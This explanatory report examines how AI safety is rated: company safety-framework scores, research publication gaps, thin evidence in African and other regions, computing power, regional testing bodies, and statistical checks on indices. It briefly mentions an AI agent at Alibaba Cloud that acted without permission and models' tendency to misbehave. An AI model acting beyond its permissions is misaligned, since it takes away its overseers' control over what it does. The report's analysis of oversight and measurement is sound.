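SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, looks more narrowly at what companies have committed to in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' safety frameworks, which are their published policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks.

The assessment used 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. One criterion is whether the company states the greatest risk it would accept, for instance as a number of deaths from a biological attack. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% for barely acknowledging it, and 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% for increasingly complete commitments. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher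 proposed each score and two others checked it.

Stelling and colleagues published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. A company that thinks it deserved 50% for its audit rules can therefore point to the passage it believes the raters misread. The AI Safety Index does not provide companies with anything as specific to dispute.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, December 2025 |
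|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | No framework to rate |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | No framework to rate |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No framework to rate |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | No framework to rate |

SaferAI also rated seven companies that the institute did not grade, including Microsoft and Amazon (18% each) and Cohere, which came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 51%.

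That last figure helps separate two kinds of gap. In governance, the best commitments add up to 75% but the median company scores 20%, so most companies could improve by copying a competitor. In risk analysis, the best commitments reach only 28%, so companies have little to copy and may first need research on how to set a sensible threshold.

SaferAI has a stake in some of the results. It helped to write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. The high score doesn't prove favouritism, since a company advised by its rater will naturally include what the rater looks for. SaferAI staff also helped to develop the standard itself, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

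The ratings go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Comparing them with SaferAI's first ratings is also risky, because those drew on all of a company's public documents and used a scale of 0 to 5, which *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes.

### Why Google DeepMind and Meta change places

Google DeepMind scores well above Meta in the AI Safety Index but one point below it in SaferAI's ratings. The index's grades for each domain show where DeepMind's lead comes from.

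| Domain in the AI Safety Index | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | C | D− |
| Safety frameworks | C | C− |
| Existential safety | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | C− | D+ |
| Information sharing | B− | D+ |

Google DeepMind and Meta are a third of a grade apart on safety frameworks, the one domain that covers the same ground as SaferAI's ratings and borrows its indicators. Most of Google DeepMind's lead comes from its testing, research, openness and record on harm. The experts marked Meta down for its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding. SaferAI counts none of this because it rates only the commitments in a company's framework.

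Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's higher rating to its detailed descriptions of how a catastrophe might happen and its firmer promises to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on wording that lets the company decide later. But the two companies' scores for identifying, analysing and treating risks each total 70 points, so Meta's lead comes entirely from governance, where it scored 15% and Google DeepMind 11%. Both scores are poor, and a slightly different weighting would reverse the order.

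Dates also matter, because both companies had updated their frameworks by the time the institute's experts graded them. SaferAI's rating is better for finding out what a company could be held to, and the index is better for judging what it does. These can differ, as when xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them.

### Objections from companies and replies from graders

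The sharpest disagreement is about whether to pause development. Anthropic's earlier policy was to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains the company's argument for changing this policy, which is that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does, so a company that slows down alone falls behind.

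Anthropic made this argument five months before the July grades, but it did not persuade the experts. They told the company to restore the promise, and one said its retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. Future of Life Institute staff found that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had also weakened their pledges, in some cases by making them depend on competitors' behaviour. Under pledges with that condition, no company will pause if each waits for the others to do so first.

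Anthropic's argument is strong if its competitors would carry on regardless of what it does. But Anthropic also says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar policies within months. If so, competitors respond to its promises, and they may respond to a weaker promise too.

Another disagreement is about which risks a framework has to cover. Cohere leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of models copying themselves, because it considers research on whether these would cause real harm still immature. SaferAI grades companies on how they explain such exclusions, and it gave Cohere no more than 10%. That seems harsh for a company that gave a reason, although by the same reasoning a company could ignore any new danger until somebody had studied it thoroughly.

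A company's practices may also be better than its public documents suggest. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but say they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly. They also accept that AI companies have had much less time than airlines to learn how to manage risk. In response to the criticism that the standard is unrealistic, they point out that a company could score 51% today by adopting what its competitors already promise.

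### What companies and universities publish

Policy ratings don't show which safety problems a company's researchers work on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities.

The study began with 9,439 papers on generative AI, most of them from OpenAlex. A keyword search for terms such as "risk", "bias" and "evaluation" narrowed the set to about half. A language model then judged which of the remaining papers were about safety or reliability, which left 1,178. A model assigned each of those to one of eight subjects based on its title and abstract.

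OpenAlex had no papers by Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected them from the company's website. The gap may help explain why ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes Bosch but not Anthropic.

Of the 1,178 papers, 383 came from the companies and 795 from the universities. With credit for joint papers divided between them, safety made up about 17% of the companies' published research on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. Most of the companies' safety research was on alignment or testing, which Strauss and colleagues regard as pre-deployment work. Research on bias came mainly from the universities.

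Part of this concentration comes from how the categories are defined. The alignment category has "pre-deployment" in its name, but the model put several papers on flattery and persuasion in it, although users meet these problems every day. For testing, two language models estimated that 15% to 35% of papers dealt substantially with deployed systems, with little difference between companies and universities, so the shortage of research on deployment is not unique to companies.

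Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for eight high-risk subjects. The table shows four of them, with credit for joint papers divided.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share about safety or reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 | 38% |

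Together, the eight subjects made up 6% of the universities' generative AI papers and 4% of the companies'. The universities published 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, but about six times as many on healthcare. Only about 16 of the 62 healthcare papers dealt with safety or reliability.

The true numbers are probably higher. The search terms listed for healthcare are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper on whether chatbots give diabetic patients bad advice could easily be missing. But these subjects would look well covered only if a better search found many more papers.

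Strauss and colleagues attribute this pattern to commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, though unpublished research inside the companies could also explain part of it. University researchers can't easily fill the gap because the companies hold the records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues propose giving verified academics limited samples of these records, auditors fuller access under confidentiality agreements, and regulators the power to demand more.

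Some of the company papers came from a list that Oscar Delaney and colleagues compiled for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Their mapping covers only technical research before deployment, so it can show which technical problems companies neglect but not, for example, how many papers they publish on hospitals. The newer count of conference papers, which runs into 2026, misses whatever companies publish only on their own websites.

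### Grading silence

Companies that disclose more give graders more to criticise. Only OpenAI disclosed whether outside testing came before or after its own use of new models, saying that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute therefore recommended that OpenAI assess a model's risks before using it widely inside the company. Other developers may do the same or worse, but none received this recommendation.

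Precise promises carry a similar risk. A draft of xAI's framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyberattack thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. California's SB 53 also gives companies a legal reason to be vague, because they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks.

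Companies can also get credit for disclosing problems. The Future of Life Institute experts praised Alibaba Cloud for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave and for dealing properly with an AI agent that had acted without permission. In the governance domain, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers, and some experts noted this in their favour, but all three got an F. Alibaba Cloud got a higher grade, a D−, despite a documented case of retaliation.

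How a company's silence affects its assessment depends on the scale used. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies whose policies contain each element, such as the nine that set capability thresholds, but does not score them.

| Comparison | If a company's documents skip a subject | If a company has no framework |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Each expert decides how much it matters | F or D− for safety frameworks |
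| SaferAI | 0% on that criterion | No rating |
| METR | The company is missing from that element's list | The company is missing from the comparison |

SaferAI lowers a company's score for omissions in its published framework but doesn't score companies that haven't published one. Six companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework, including Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), had not done so. If SaferAI had given each of them 0%, the median score would have dropped from 18% to 13.5%.

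Suppose a grader checks ten safety practices at two companies. Company A reports on all ten, and six are good. Company B reports on only four, all of them good.

| Treatment of silence | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 60% | 40% |
| Left out of the calculation | 60% | 100% |
| Filled in with an industry average of 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Shown as a range | 60% | 40–100% |

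Leaving out the missing answers rewards Company B for hiding its failures. Counting missing answers as failures removes that reward, but it may underrate a company that works carefully and publishes little. Reporting a range is the least misleading of the four options, though readers can't tell from it which company is safer.

The AI Safety Index can penalise a company twice for publishing little. The company loses marks for information sharing, and may lose more in every domain where the experts find nothing to assess. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Graders could reduce this problem by reporting, beside each grade, how many indicators were based on evidence. The audits that Illinois will require under its new law, SB 315, could help more if the auditors see what companies do and publish enough of what they find.

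## Regions where the evidence is thin

A company that publishes little has usually chosen to, but a country can appear to publish little for other reasons, and surveyors often can't tell which reason applies. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings, so this problem is probably worst in lower-income and non-English-speaking countries, which outsiders know least about.

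Suppose a surveyor asks whether three countries have a procedure for hospitals to follow when an AI system fails. The first has none. The second has a good one that hospital staff rehearse every year, but it is stored on the health ministry's internal server. The third published its procedure in Amharic, as a scanned image that search engines can't read. A surveyor who searches the web in English finds nothing for any of them. If the survey records "no evidence found" as "no", all three get the same score, although they need different things.

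| The capacity is | How a surveyor could find out | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | An official or local expert confirms it | Money and staff to create it |
| Unpublished | An interview, or a confidential look at the document | Publication, where that is safe |
| Out of the survey's reach | A search in the local language by someone who knows where ministries post documents | A better survey |

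A donor who trusted the three identical scores might pay to write procedures for two countries that already have them.

The World Internet Conference assessors used this rule for their 24 countries. It can reasonably be defended only for unpublished capacity, because governments would otherwise get credit for what nobody can check. But the Amharic procedure is public to the people who need it, even though the surveyor can't read it.

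### How a weak search creates a gap

The rule would do less damage if searches missed the same share of evidence in every region. Suppose two regions have 20 countries each, and 10 countries in each region have a hospital procedure. Searchers find nine of the procedures in region A but only four in region B.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a procedure | 10 | 10 |
| Recorded as "yes" | 9 | 4 |
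| Recorded as "no" | 11 | 16 |
| Share of "no" answers that are wrong | 9% | 38% |

Region A looks more than twice as well prepared, and the entire difference comes from the search.

Surveyors can estimate how much they are missing by having two teams search separately, a method ecologists use to count fish:

measures that exist ≈ (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both

If a local team finds 30 measures, an overseas team finds 12, and nine appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 12 ÷ 9, or 40. The overseas team found only nine of the local team's 30, so it is probably missing about 70% of what exists. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same things. The method helps with published evidence that is hard to reach, but not with unpublished evidence, such as a document on an internal server, because neither team can find it.

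More answer codes would also help. "Confirmed absent" would require a statement from somebody in a position to know, "reported but unpublished" would cover the rehearsed hospital procedure, and "not found" would come with a list of the languages and websites searched. Only "confirmed absent" would establish a gap. Confirming absences takes time but is feasible. If a third of the 3,120 answers in the 24-country assessment were "no" and each took an hour to check, one person could check them all in about six months.

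### An index with researchers in 135 countries

The second edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) uses regional researchers to extend its reach. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, publishes the index. According to the press release on Zawya, a network of 135 regional experts helped compare 135 countries on AI in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety. The evidence dates from November 2023 to September 2025.

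The average score is about 35 out of 100. Countries in the Global North average 55, and those in the Global South (roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) average 27. Africa has the lowest regional average, 22. The scores measure how well countries protect human rights in general, and only one of the five dimensions is about safety, so a country with a low total isn't necessarily bad at handling dangerous models.

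The researchers found evidence of implementation for 55% of active frameworks (the laws, strategies and guidelines that a government has adopted) overall, and for 45% of those in the Global South. The index's other averages imply that the Global North and Global South have similar total numbers of frameworks, which would put the Global North's figure at about 65%.

Some of that 20-point difference could come from the search for evidence. If governments in the Global South also implemented 65% of their frameworks, but researchers could find evidence for only seven in ten of those, the result would be about 45%. This probably isn't the full explanation, because 78% of the South's frameworks are non-binding, compared with 42% of the North's, and a government can neglect a non-binding framework without breaking any law. Still, the finding concerns evidence of implementation, not implementation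 itself.

Since the first edition of the index, the average country in the Global South has gone from having frameworks on 2.5 of the tracked topics to 4.7, an increase of 88%. The Global North average rose from 8.2 to 11.1, an increase of 35%. The South's coverage is growing faster in percentage terms, but the gap between the two has widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

### What local researchers add, and what they cost

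Local researchers can correct scores that are too high or too low. A researcher in Dakar can read a decree that exists only in French and telephone the ministry, and she may know that the committee created by the decree has never met. An overseas team would probably give the country credit for the committee and miss whatever a smaller agency was doing without a decree.

Collecting the data takes a lot of labour. Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) puts the second edition's network at more than 150 researchers and its evidence at over 100,000 data points. A recruitment notice, Nexa Center's *Invitation to Collaborate*, asked for about 20 hours of training, then 40 to 60 hours of collecting and reviewing data. With around 740 data points per country, that leaves three to five minutes for each on average. Many probably take no time, since a researcher who finds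 no law on a topic can skip the questions about its contents, but researchers still can't have much time to telephone ministries.

The bigger problem with giving each country its own researcher is inconsistency. Nobody can tell whether a country looks weak because it does little on AI safety or because its researcher was strict. Two researchers may read the same vague sentence about "safe and trustworthy AI" in a national strategy, and only one of them will count it as a safety measure. Central reviewers can catch some of these differences, but they can't easily overrule a researcher about a document they can't read.

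One remedy is to give every researcher the same invented country to score. If most give it about 50 and one gives it 35, the organisers know to recheck that person's scores for their real country. Researchers from neighbouring countries could also swap a tenth of their files. Neither remedy helps when researchers are afraid of their government. The index found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries, and a researcher in one of them may hesitate to record it.

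Funding is another weakness. IDRC, Canada's development research agency, lists the US Agency for International Development among the first edition's funders, but the press release for the second edition does not list it. A survey that depends on a few foreign donors can lose its next edition to a budget cut abroad.

### AI safety as seen from Africa

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) used the first edition of the index to assess AI safety in 41 African countries. They found evidence of activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in 11, and write that "no evidence could be found" for the other 30. In the abstract, they treat this lack of evidence as a lack of activity, listing it among several "severe gaps" and reporting that only 26.8% of countries show any concrete activity.

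South Africa published a draft national AI policy framework with a section on safety and security in 2024, too late for the first edition, whose evidence stopped in November 2023, as Segun and colleagues note in a footnote. Other entries seem to overstate what countries have done. Kenya was the only country with evidence from government policy, government action and non-state groups, but the policy document was a digital plan that called for a future AI strategy to ensure safety. The count of 11 may therefore leave out some countries that are doing something and include others that aren't doing much.

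The finding that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute is firmer, since governments normally announce new institutes. The count also understates what countries could build on, since 36 of the continent's 54 countries had data protection laws and 39 had laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. The 24-country assessment would have left out any of these laws that didn't mention AI.

The agenda uses the main categories of the first *International AI Safety Report* (misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society) but gives different examples. In Ghana, criminals have used deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile-money scams, and OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write political comments around the presidential election. Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, but activists feared the police would use the cameras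 against the opposition. Kenya's outsourcing association counts almost two million digital workers, many of whom could lose work to chatbots. A dump in Accra receives an estimated 15,000 tons of electronic waste, and demand for new AI hardware may add to it.

Some of this evidence is weak. The agenda says deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during Ethiopia's Tigray war, but the BBC report it cites is about Facebook's algorithms. AI may have done more to spread hate speech in that war than to generate it, and those problems have different remedies.

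The African list overlaps with the Delphi panel's top five risks, which include false information and the centralisation of power. It differs more in who causes the harm. Much of the agenda concerns foreign companies that own the models and data centres, and governments that buy surveillance tools. It includes little about biological weapons. The Delphi panel had too few African members to show whether African specialists in general would rank the risks this way, and one agenda can't represent the whole continent.

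To address these harms, Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute that would test locally developed models, study regional risks and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. They also want an early warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages. An annual African Union forum would publish a report on incidents and governance gaps and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states. The other two proposals are public education about AI and a rights-based approach to policy.

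Part of this has begun with a multi-year grant to the Global Center on AI Governance and the University of Cape Town to set up an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. The hub's staff and subject are African, but its funding is Canadian and British public money. The centre also produced the index and employs several people who worked on the agenda, including the agenda's first two authors. An organisation that measures a gap, recommends an institute and then receives money for something similar has an interest in the gap being large. That doesn't make the finding wrong, but an independent count would be useful.

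### Looking for counterparts in Asia and Latin America

Comparable surveys of AI safety from within South-East Asia or Latin America are hard to find. By the reasoning above, they should count as "not found", because a ministry or university may well have published one in Indonesian, Vietnamese or Portuguese that an English-speaking reader would not come across.

The closest Latin American work is *Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank. It uses a global database of AI policies and initiatives to examine how a country's wealth and other characteristics relate to the policies it makes. Although Brazilians chose the questions, the survey isn't about Brazil or its neighbours. It also counts policies, whereas the African agenda starts from harms. It therefore shows which governments have acted, but doesn't identify the scams or failures that worry people in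 São Paulo.

Both approaches found mostly non-binding measures. The Igarapé Institute found hundreds of AI policies and initiatives but few binding rules, and the *Global Index on Responsible AI* classed 164 of 215 recent frameworks as non-binding.

EWMI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)* names LIRNEasia, an Asian policy research group, and ILDA, a Latin American open-data organisation, as partners. The index gives both regions scores comparable with Africa's. But an index has to use the same questions for every country, so it can't replace an agenda in which people from a region choose the questions.

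### Who has the computing power

Anyone testing frontier models from Nairobi or Jakarta needs chips to run them on, or permission to use someone else's. The UN panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters (groups of chips that work together as one machine), China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%.

These figures cover only known AI supercomputers. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), whose data cover an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. The data include about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. If they cover 15% of the total and the United States has 60% of the rest, its true share would be about 62%.

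Pilz and colleagues checked the country shares against other data and think they are probably robust. They are less sure about past shares. China's share appeared to reach 40% in early 2022, but that may only reflect which systems they knew about. The United States' wide lead is safe to cite, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

The qualification disappeared as people repeated the figures. The panel's own summary refers to "the world's top 500 AI supercomputers", without "known", and UN News (2026) also left the word out. The Indian Express then described the 75%, which came from a sample, as a share of global AI computing capacity, although it also quoted the panel's more careful sentence.

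A cluster's location also doesn't determine who can use it, because many owners rent out their machines over the internet. A tester in Kenya can rent American chips, though a company or government could cut off that access. Testing a model takes far less computing power than making one, so no testing body needs anything like xAI's Colossus, the largest cluster in the data. Colossus had about $7 billion of hardware, nearly 80 times the British AI Security Institute's yearly budget. For closed models, testers usually send questions to the developer's computers, so an access agreement matters more than a local data centre.

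A lack of computing power is still an obstacle for the poorest testers. Segun and colleagues say that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and that this shortage makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated tests. Long tests of agents cost money even on rented machines.

### Whether every country needs its own testing body

A model that can help someone break into a power company's network in London can probably do the same in Accra. It would be wasteful for 55 African governments to each test this. The answers to other questions differ by country, so it makes sense to decide task by task whether to test locally.

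| Task | How much the answer depends on the country | A sensible place for the work |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model's ability to attack computer networks | Little | A few well-equipped centres that share results |
| Testing safeguards against mobile-money fraud in Kiswahili | A good deal, but neighbours share the language | A regional centre with local testers |
| Checking a system that a ministry wants to buy | A lot | National staff with shared tools |
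| Switching off a system that is hurting people | Entirely | A national authority |

Cost is the simplest argument for regional centres. If each of the African Union's 55 members spent $10 million a year, the lower estimate for the American testing centre, the total would be $550 million, and none of them could match the British institute. One joint centre with the British budget of nearly $90 million would cost each member about $1.6 million, and 55 governments would not have to compete for the same few specialists. The United Nations panel suggests that countries pool resources to develop AI, which may need more money, data, energy and talent than most can find alone.

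Countries with a common language have another reason to share test questions. The panel reports that models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little digital text, and that safeguards may not fit how people misuse models locally. It cites an East African scam that uses mobile money and local languages. Test questions translated from an American set would miss such a scam, but a set written in Kiswahili by people who know the scam could be used in Kenya, Tanzania and other countries.

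A regional centre would still have to choose which languages to cover. A test set in 25 languages is ambitious, but the panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 languages worldwide now have enough data and use for AI developers to include them. Segun and colleagues worry that technology companies will favour the most profitable African languages and create a new hierarchy. A regional centre short of money could easily do the same. A national government might serve speakers of its own small languages better, if it has the staff.

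The strongest reason for national capacity is authority. A regional centre can tell a government that a hospital's AI system is dangerous, but it normally can't order the hospital to turn it off. It may also lack access to secret information, since neighbouring governments don't always share intelligence. And a government with no specialists of its own can't judge whether the centre's findings apply to the version of a model that its ministries use. If a developer cut off a shared centre, every member would lose access too.

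National control is also risky when the government causes the harm. A testing body that answers to the interior minister is unlikely to publish an unflattering report on police cameras. A regional body might be freer to do so, but it could be just as reluctant if its board is made up of governments. A university hub may be more independent than either, but only while it has grant funding.

A country of two million people might need at least four or five officials who can understand a foreign test report, run a shared set of tests on a system before a ministry buys it, and reach whoever has the power to switch it off.

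## Checking a map before relying on it

A government with only four or five such officials might read in a gap map that it should spend its money on incident reporting. The officials can test that advice before following it. Most of the tests need only simple arithmetic on the published figures, but one needs evidence that nobody has collected yet.

### How much one country can change

In a survey of 24 countries, regrading one country moves a result by 1/24, or 4.2 percentage points. The World Internet Conference assessors write that fewer than 30% of the countries they surveyed have stable arrangements for exchanging warnings across borders, based on a count of seven of 24, or 29%. If they misjudged one country and the true count is eight, the share is 33% and the statement is false.

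| Countries in the group | Effect of regrading one country on one indicator |
|---|---|
| 24 (all) | 4.2 points |
| 13 (high income) | 7.7 points |
| 8 (upper-middle income) | 12.5 points |
| 3 (lower-middle and low income) | 33.3 points |

The assessors' chart of income groups combines all the indicators in a dimension, so one regrading moves its bars less than a reader would expect from the table.

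The map's reliability depends on how likely each grade is to be right. A margin of sampling error doesn't apply, because the assessors chose the countries rather than drawing them at random. If each grade had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an indicator would have a 71% chance of at least one wrong grade among its 24 (1 − 0.95²⁴). A reader can safely call deployment controls (five countries in the top tiers), incident reporting (six) and cross-border warnings (seven) weak, but the counts are too close to tell which is weakest.

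### The weight that reverses a ranking

Suppose an index has two pillars, testing and incident response. Country A scores 80 for testing and 40 for response, and country B scores 50 and 65.

| Weight on testing | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| 50% | 60.0 | 57.5 |
| 45% | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| 40% | 56.0 | 59.0 |

Equal weights put A ahead, but a weight of 45% on testing already puts B ahead. Few surveyors could explain why 50% is right and 45% is wrong. When two countries each lead on one pillar, a reader can find the tipping point directly:

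tipping weight on testing = B's lead in response ÷ (A's lead in testing + B's lead in response)

Here the tipping point is 25 ÷ (30 + 25), or 45%. The closer it is to the weight the surveyors chose, the less the order of A and B means. If A led on both pillars, no choice of weights could put B ahead.

Some published results pass this test easily. In the AGILE Index, Zeng and colleagues report average scores on four pillars for high-income countries and for the rest. High-income countries lead by 24 points on AI development and 20 on governance instruments, but trail by one on governance environment and three on effectiveness. With equal weights, they lead by 10 points overall. That lead would disappear only if the two pillars on which they trail received about 92% of the weight, split equally between them.

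### Whether two coders would agree

Someone has to read each law or notice and decide whether it counts. If two people do this separately for the same documents, how often they agree shows how much the results depend on the reader.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

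They agree on 80 answers, which sounds good. But two people who each said "yes" to a random 30% of the answers would both say "yes" 9% of the time and both say "no" 49% of the time, so they would agree on 58% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

This gives (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42, or 0.52. The coders achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

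Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every answer is "no", as may happen with a rare arrangement. Suppose two coders each answer "yes" to six questions out of 100, but only two of these questions are the same. They agree on 92% of the answers, yet kappa is only 0.29. At least one coder found the arrangement in ten cases, but both found it in only two. Because a few disagreements about rare cases can lower kappa sharply, surveyors would do best to publish the whole table of answers.

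The World Internet Conference assessors give no such figure in their methods appendix, and Zeng and colleagues give none for the AGILE Index. The assessors do say that researchers verified and reviewed the evidence behind each judgement. That should catch obvious mistakes, but a reviewer who sees the first answer is more likely to agree with it than someone who judges the evidence without seeing that answer.

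AI tools complicate this further. The World Internet Conference assessors used "supporting tools" to organise their information, but didn't name them or say whether any used AI. The *Global Index for AI Safety* used DeepSeek-R1 to help identify safety papers. If an AI tool collects the documents and two people then code them, they could agree on every answer, giving a kappa of 1, and still both miss a law that the tool never found. A second run of the same model may well miss the same law.

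A more useful test is to pick 100 "no" answers at random and have someone search for evidence by hand, without seeing what the tool found. If that person finds evidence for six of them, the error rate among the "no" answers is probably between 3% and 12%.

Even a low error rate can matter when a grade requires several facts. An A for incident reporting requires three. If searchers have a 90% chance of finding each fact where it exists, they will find all three only 73% of the time. If eight countries qualified, about six would therefore get the grade. The assessors found six, which doesn't show that they missed any countries but is consistent with a fairly good search that missed two.

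### When two indices disagree

Comparing one map with another is a quick way to find results that depend on method. The table shows six countries in the two indices that Yi Zeng's team published in 2025.

| Country | AGILE Index, July 2025 | *Global Index for AI Safety*, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1st, above 60 points | 3rd, 72.7 points |
| United States | 2nd, above 60 | 1st, 76.0 |
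| Germany | Above 60 | 9th, 49.4 |
| Netherlands | 50 to 60 | 12th, 40.2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 50 to 60 | 19th, 26.4 |
| Sweden | 50 to 60 | 31st, 21.9 |

The Netherlands and Sweden are in the same band of the AGILE Index but 19 places apart in the safety index. Much of this difference comes from what the two indices measure. A country can earn points in the AGILE Index for its software developers and the share of women among its AI researchers, neither of which counts in the safety index. The safety index gives more weight to ten international activities on AI risk, of which the Netherlands had joined five and Sweden one. Both results could be right, so a reader has to choose the index that fits their question.

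Two surveys really disagree when their results differ on the same question. The AGILE rules give an EU member full marks for having a general AI law if it applies an EU-wide one. The safety index gave no European country credit for the AI Act, although the Act was already in force. Sweden, an EU member, is therefore scored differently under the two, and one of the scores needs to be corrected or at least defended.

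Agreement between the two indices is weaker evidence than it seems, because they have the same lead scientist and take their paper counts from the same bibliography. Five of the nine declarations and meetings that count towards international participation in the AGILE Index also count in the safety index. When both indices place the United States and China near the top, those results are partly based on the same evidence.

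Agreement between separate organisations is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that either is measuring the right thing. For example, the Global Health Security Index and the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary World Health Organization review, both rate how well countries are prepared for a pandemic. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found a correlation of 0.82 between the two, where 1 would be a perfect match. Neither helped to predict how soon countries detected their first case of COVID-19, and their correlations with deaths were weak, at 0.31 and 0.37.

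### How COVID-19 tested the pandemic indices

No comparable test exists for AI readiness, so the Global Health Security (GHS) Index is the closest precedent. It came out in October 2019, weeks before the pandemic, and scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms and general risk. The United States came first with 83.5 points and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

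Both went on to have severe outbreaks. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, lists six analyses from between March and October 2020, all of which found countries with higher scores did worse. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* sums up most published attempts by saying the index had failed its first real test.

Goldschmidt thought these researchers had judged too early, and repeated the comparison for 20 European countries as the pandemic went on.

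| Date | Correlation between GHS score and COVID-19 death rate |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

Higher scores on the index were associated with more deaths in the first row and fewer in the last. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in July 2020, before the virus had hit them hard, and some of the highest a year later. However, national income per person predicted excess mortality (deaths above the number expected from earlier years) about as well as the index did, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.69, so a health minister could have made nearly the same forecast without the index.

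Another reply is that countries record different shares of their deaths. A country that records 90% of its 1,000 deaths reports 900, while a country of the same size that records half of its 1,200 deaths reports 600 and appears to have done better. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that better-prepared countries recorded a larger share of their cases and deaths. The table shows how the result changes when the analysis corrects for this difference in recording. A ratio below 1 means that countries with higher GHS scores had lower death rates than others of similar income.

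| Death rate 300 days after the first case | Ratio for a GHS score 10% higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Corrected for missing deaths | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Also corrected for age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

The corrections turn a slightly bad result into a slightly good one, though the last interval only just reaches the point where the index makes no difference.

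The largest analysis, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), is harder for defenders of the index to answer. It covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and corrected for unreported deaths, age, altitude, income and other conditions. None of the 12 preparedness measures it tested, including the two indices and their components, had a meaningful association with how many people caught the virus or with the share of infected people who died.

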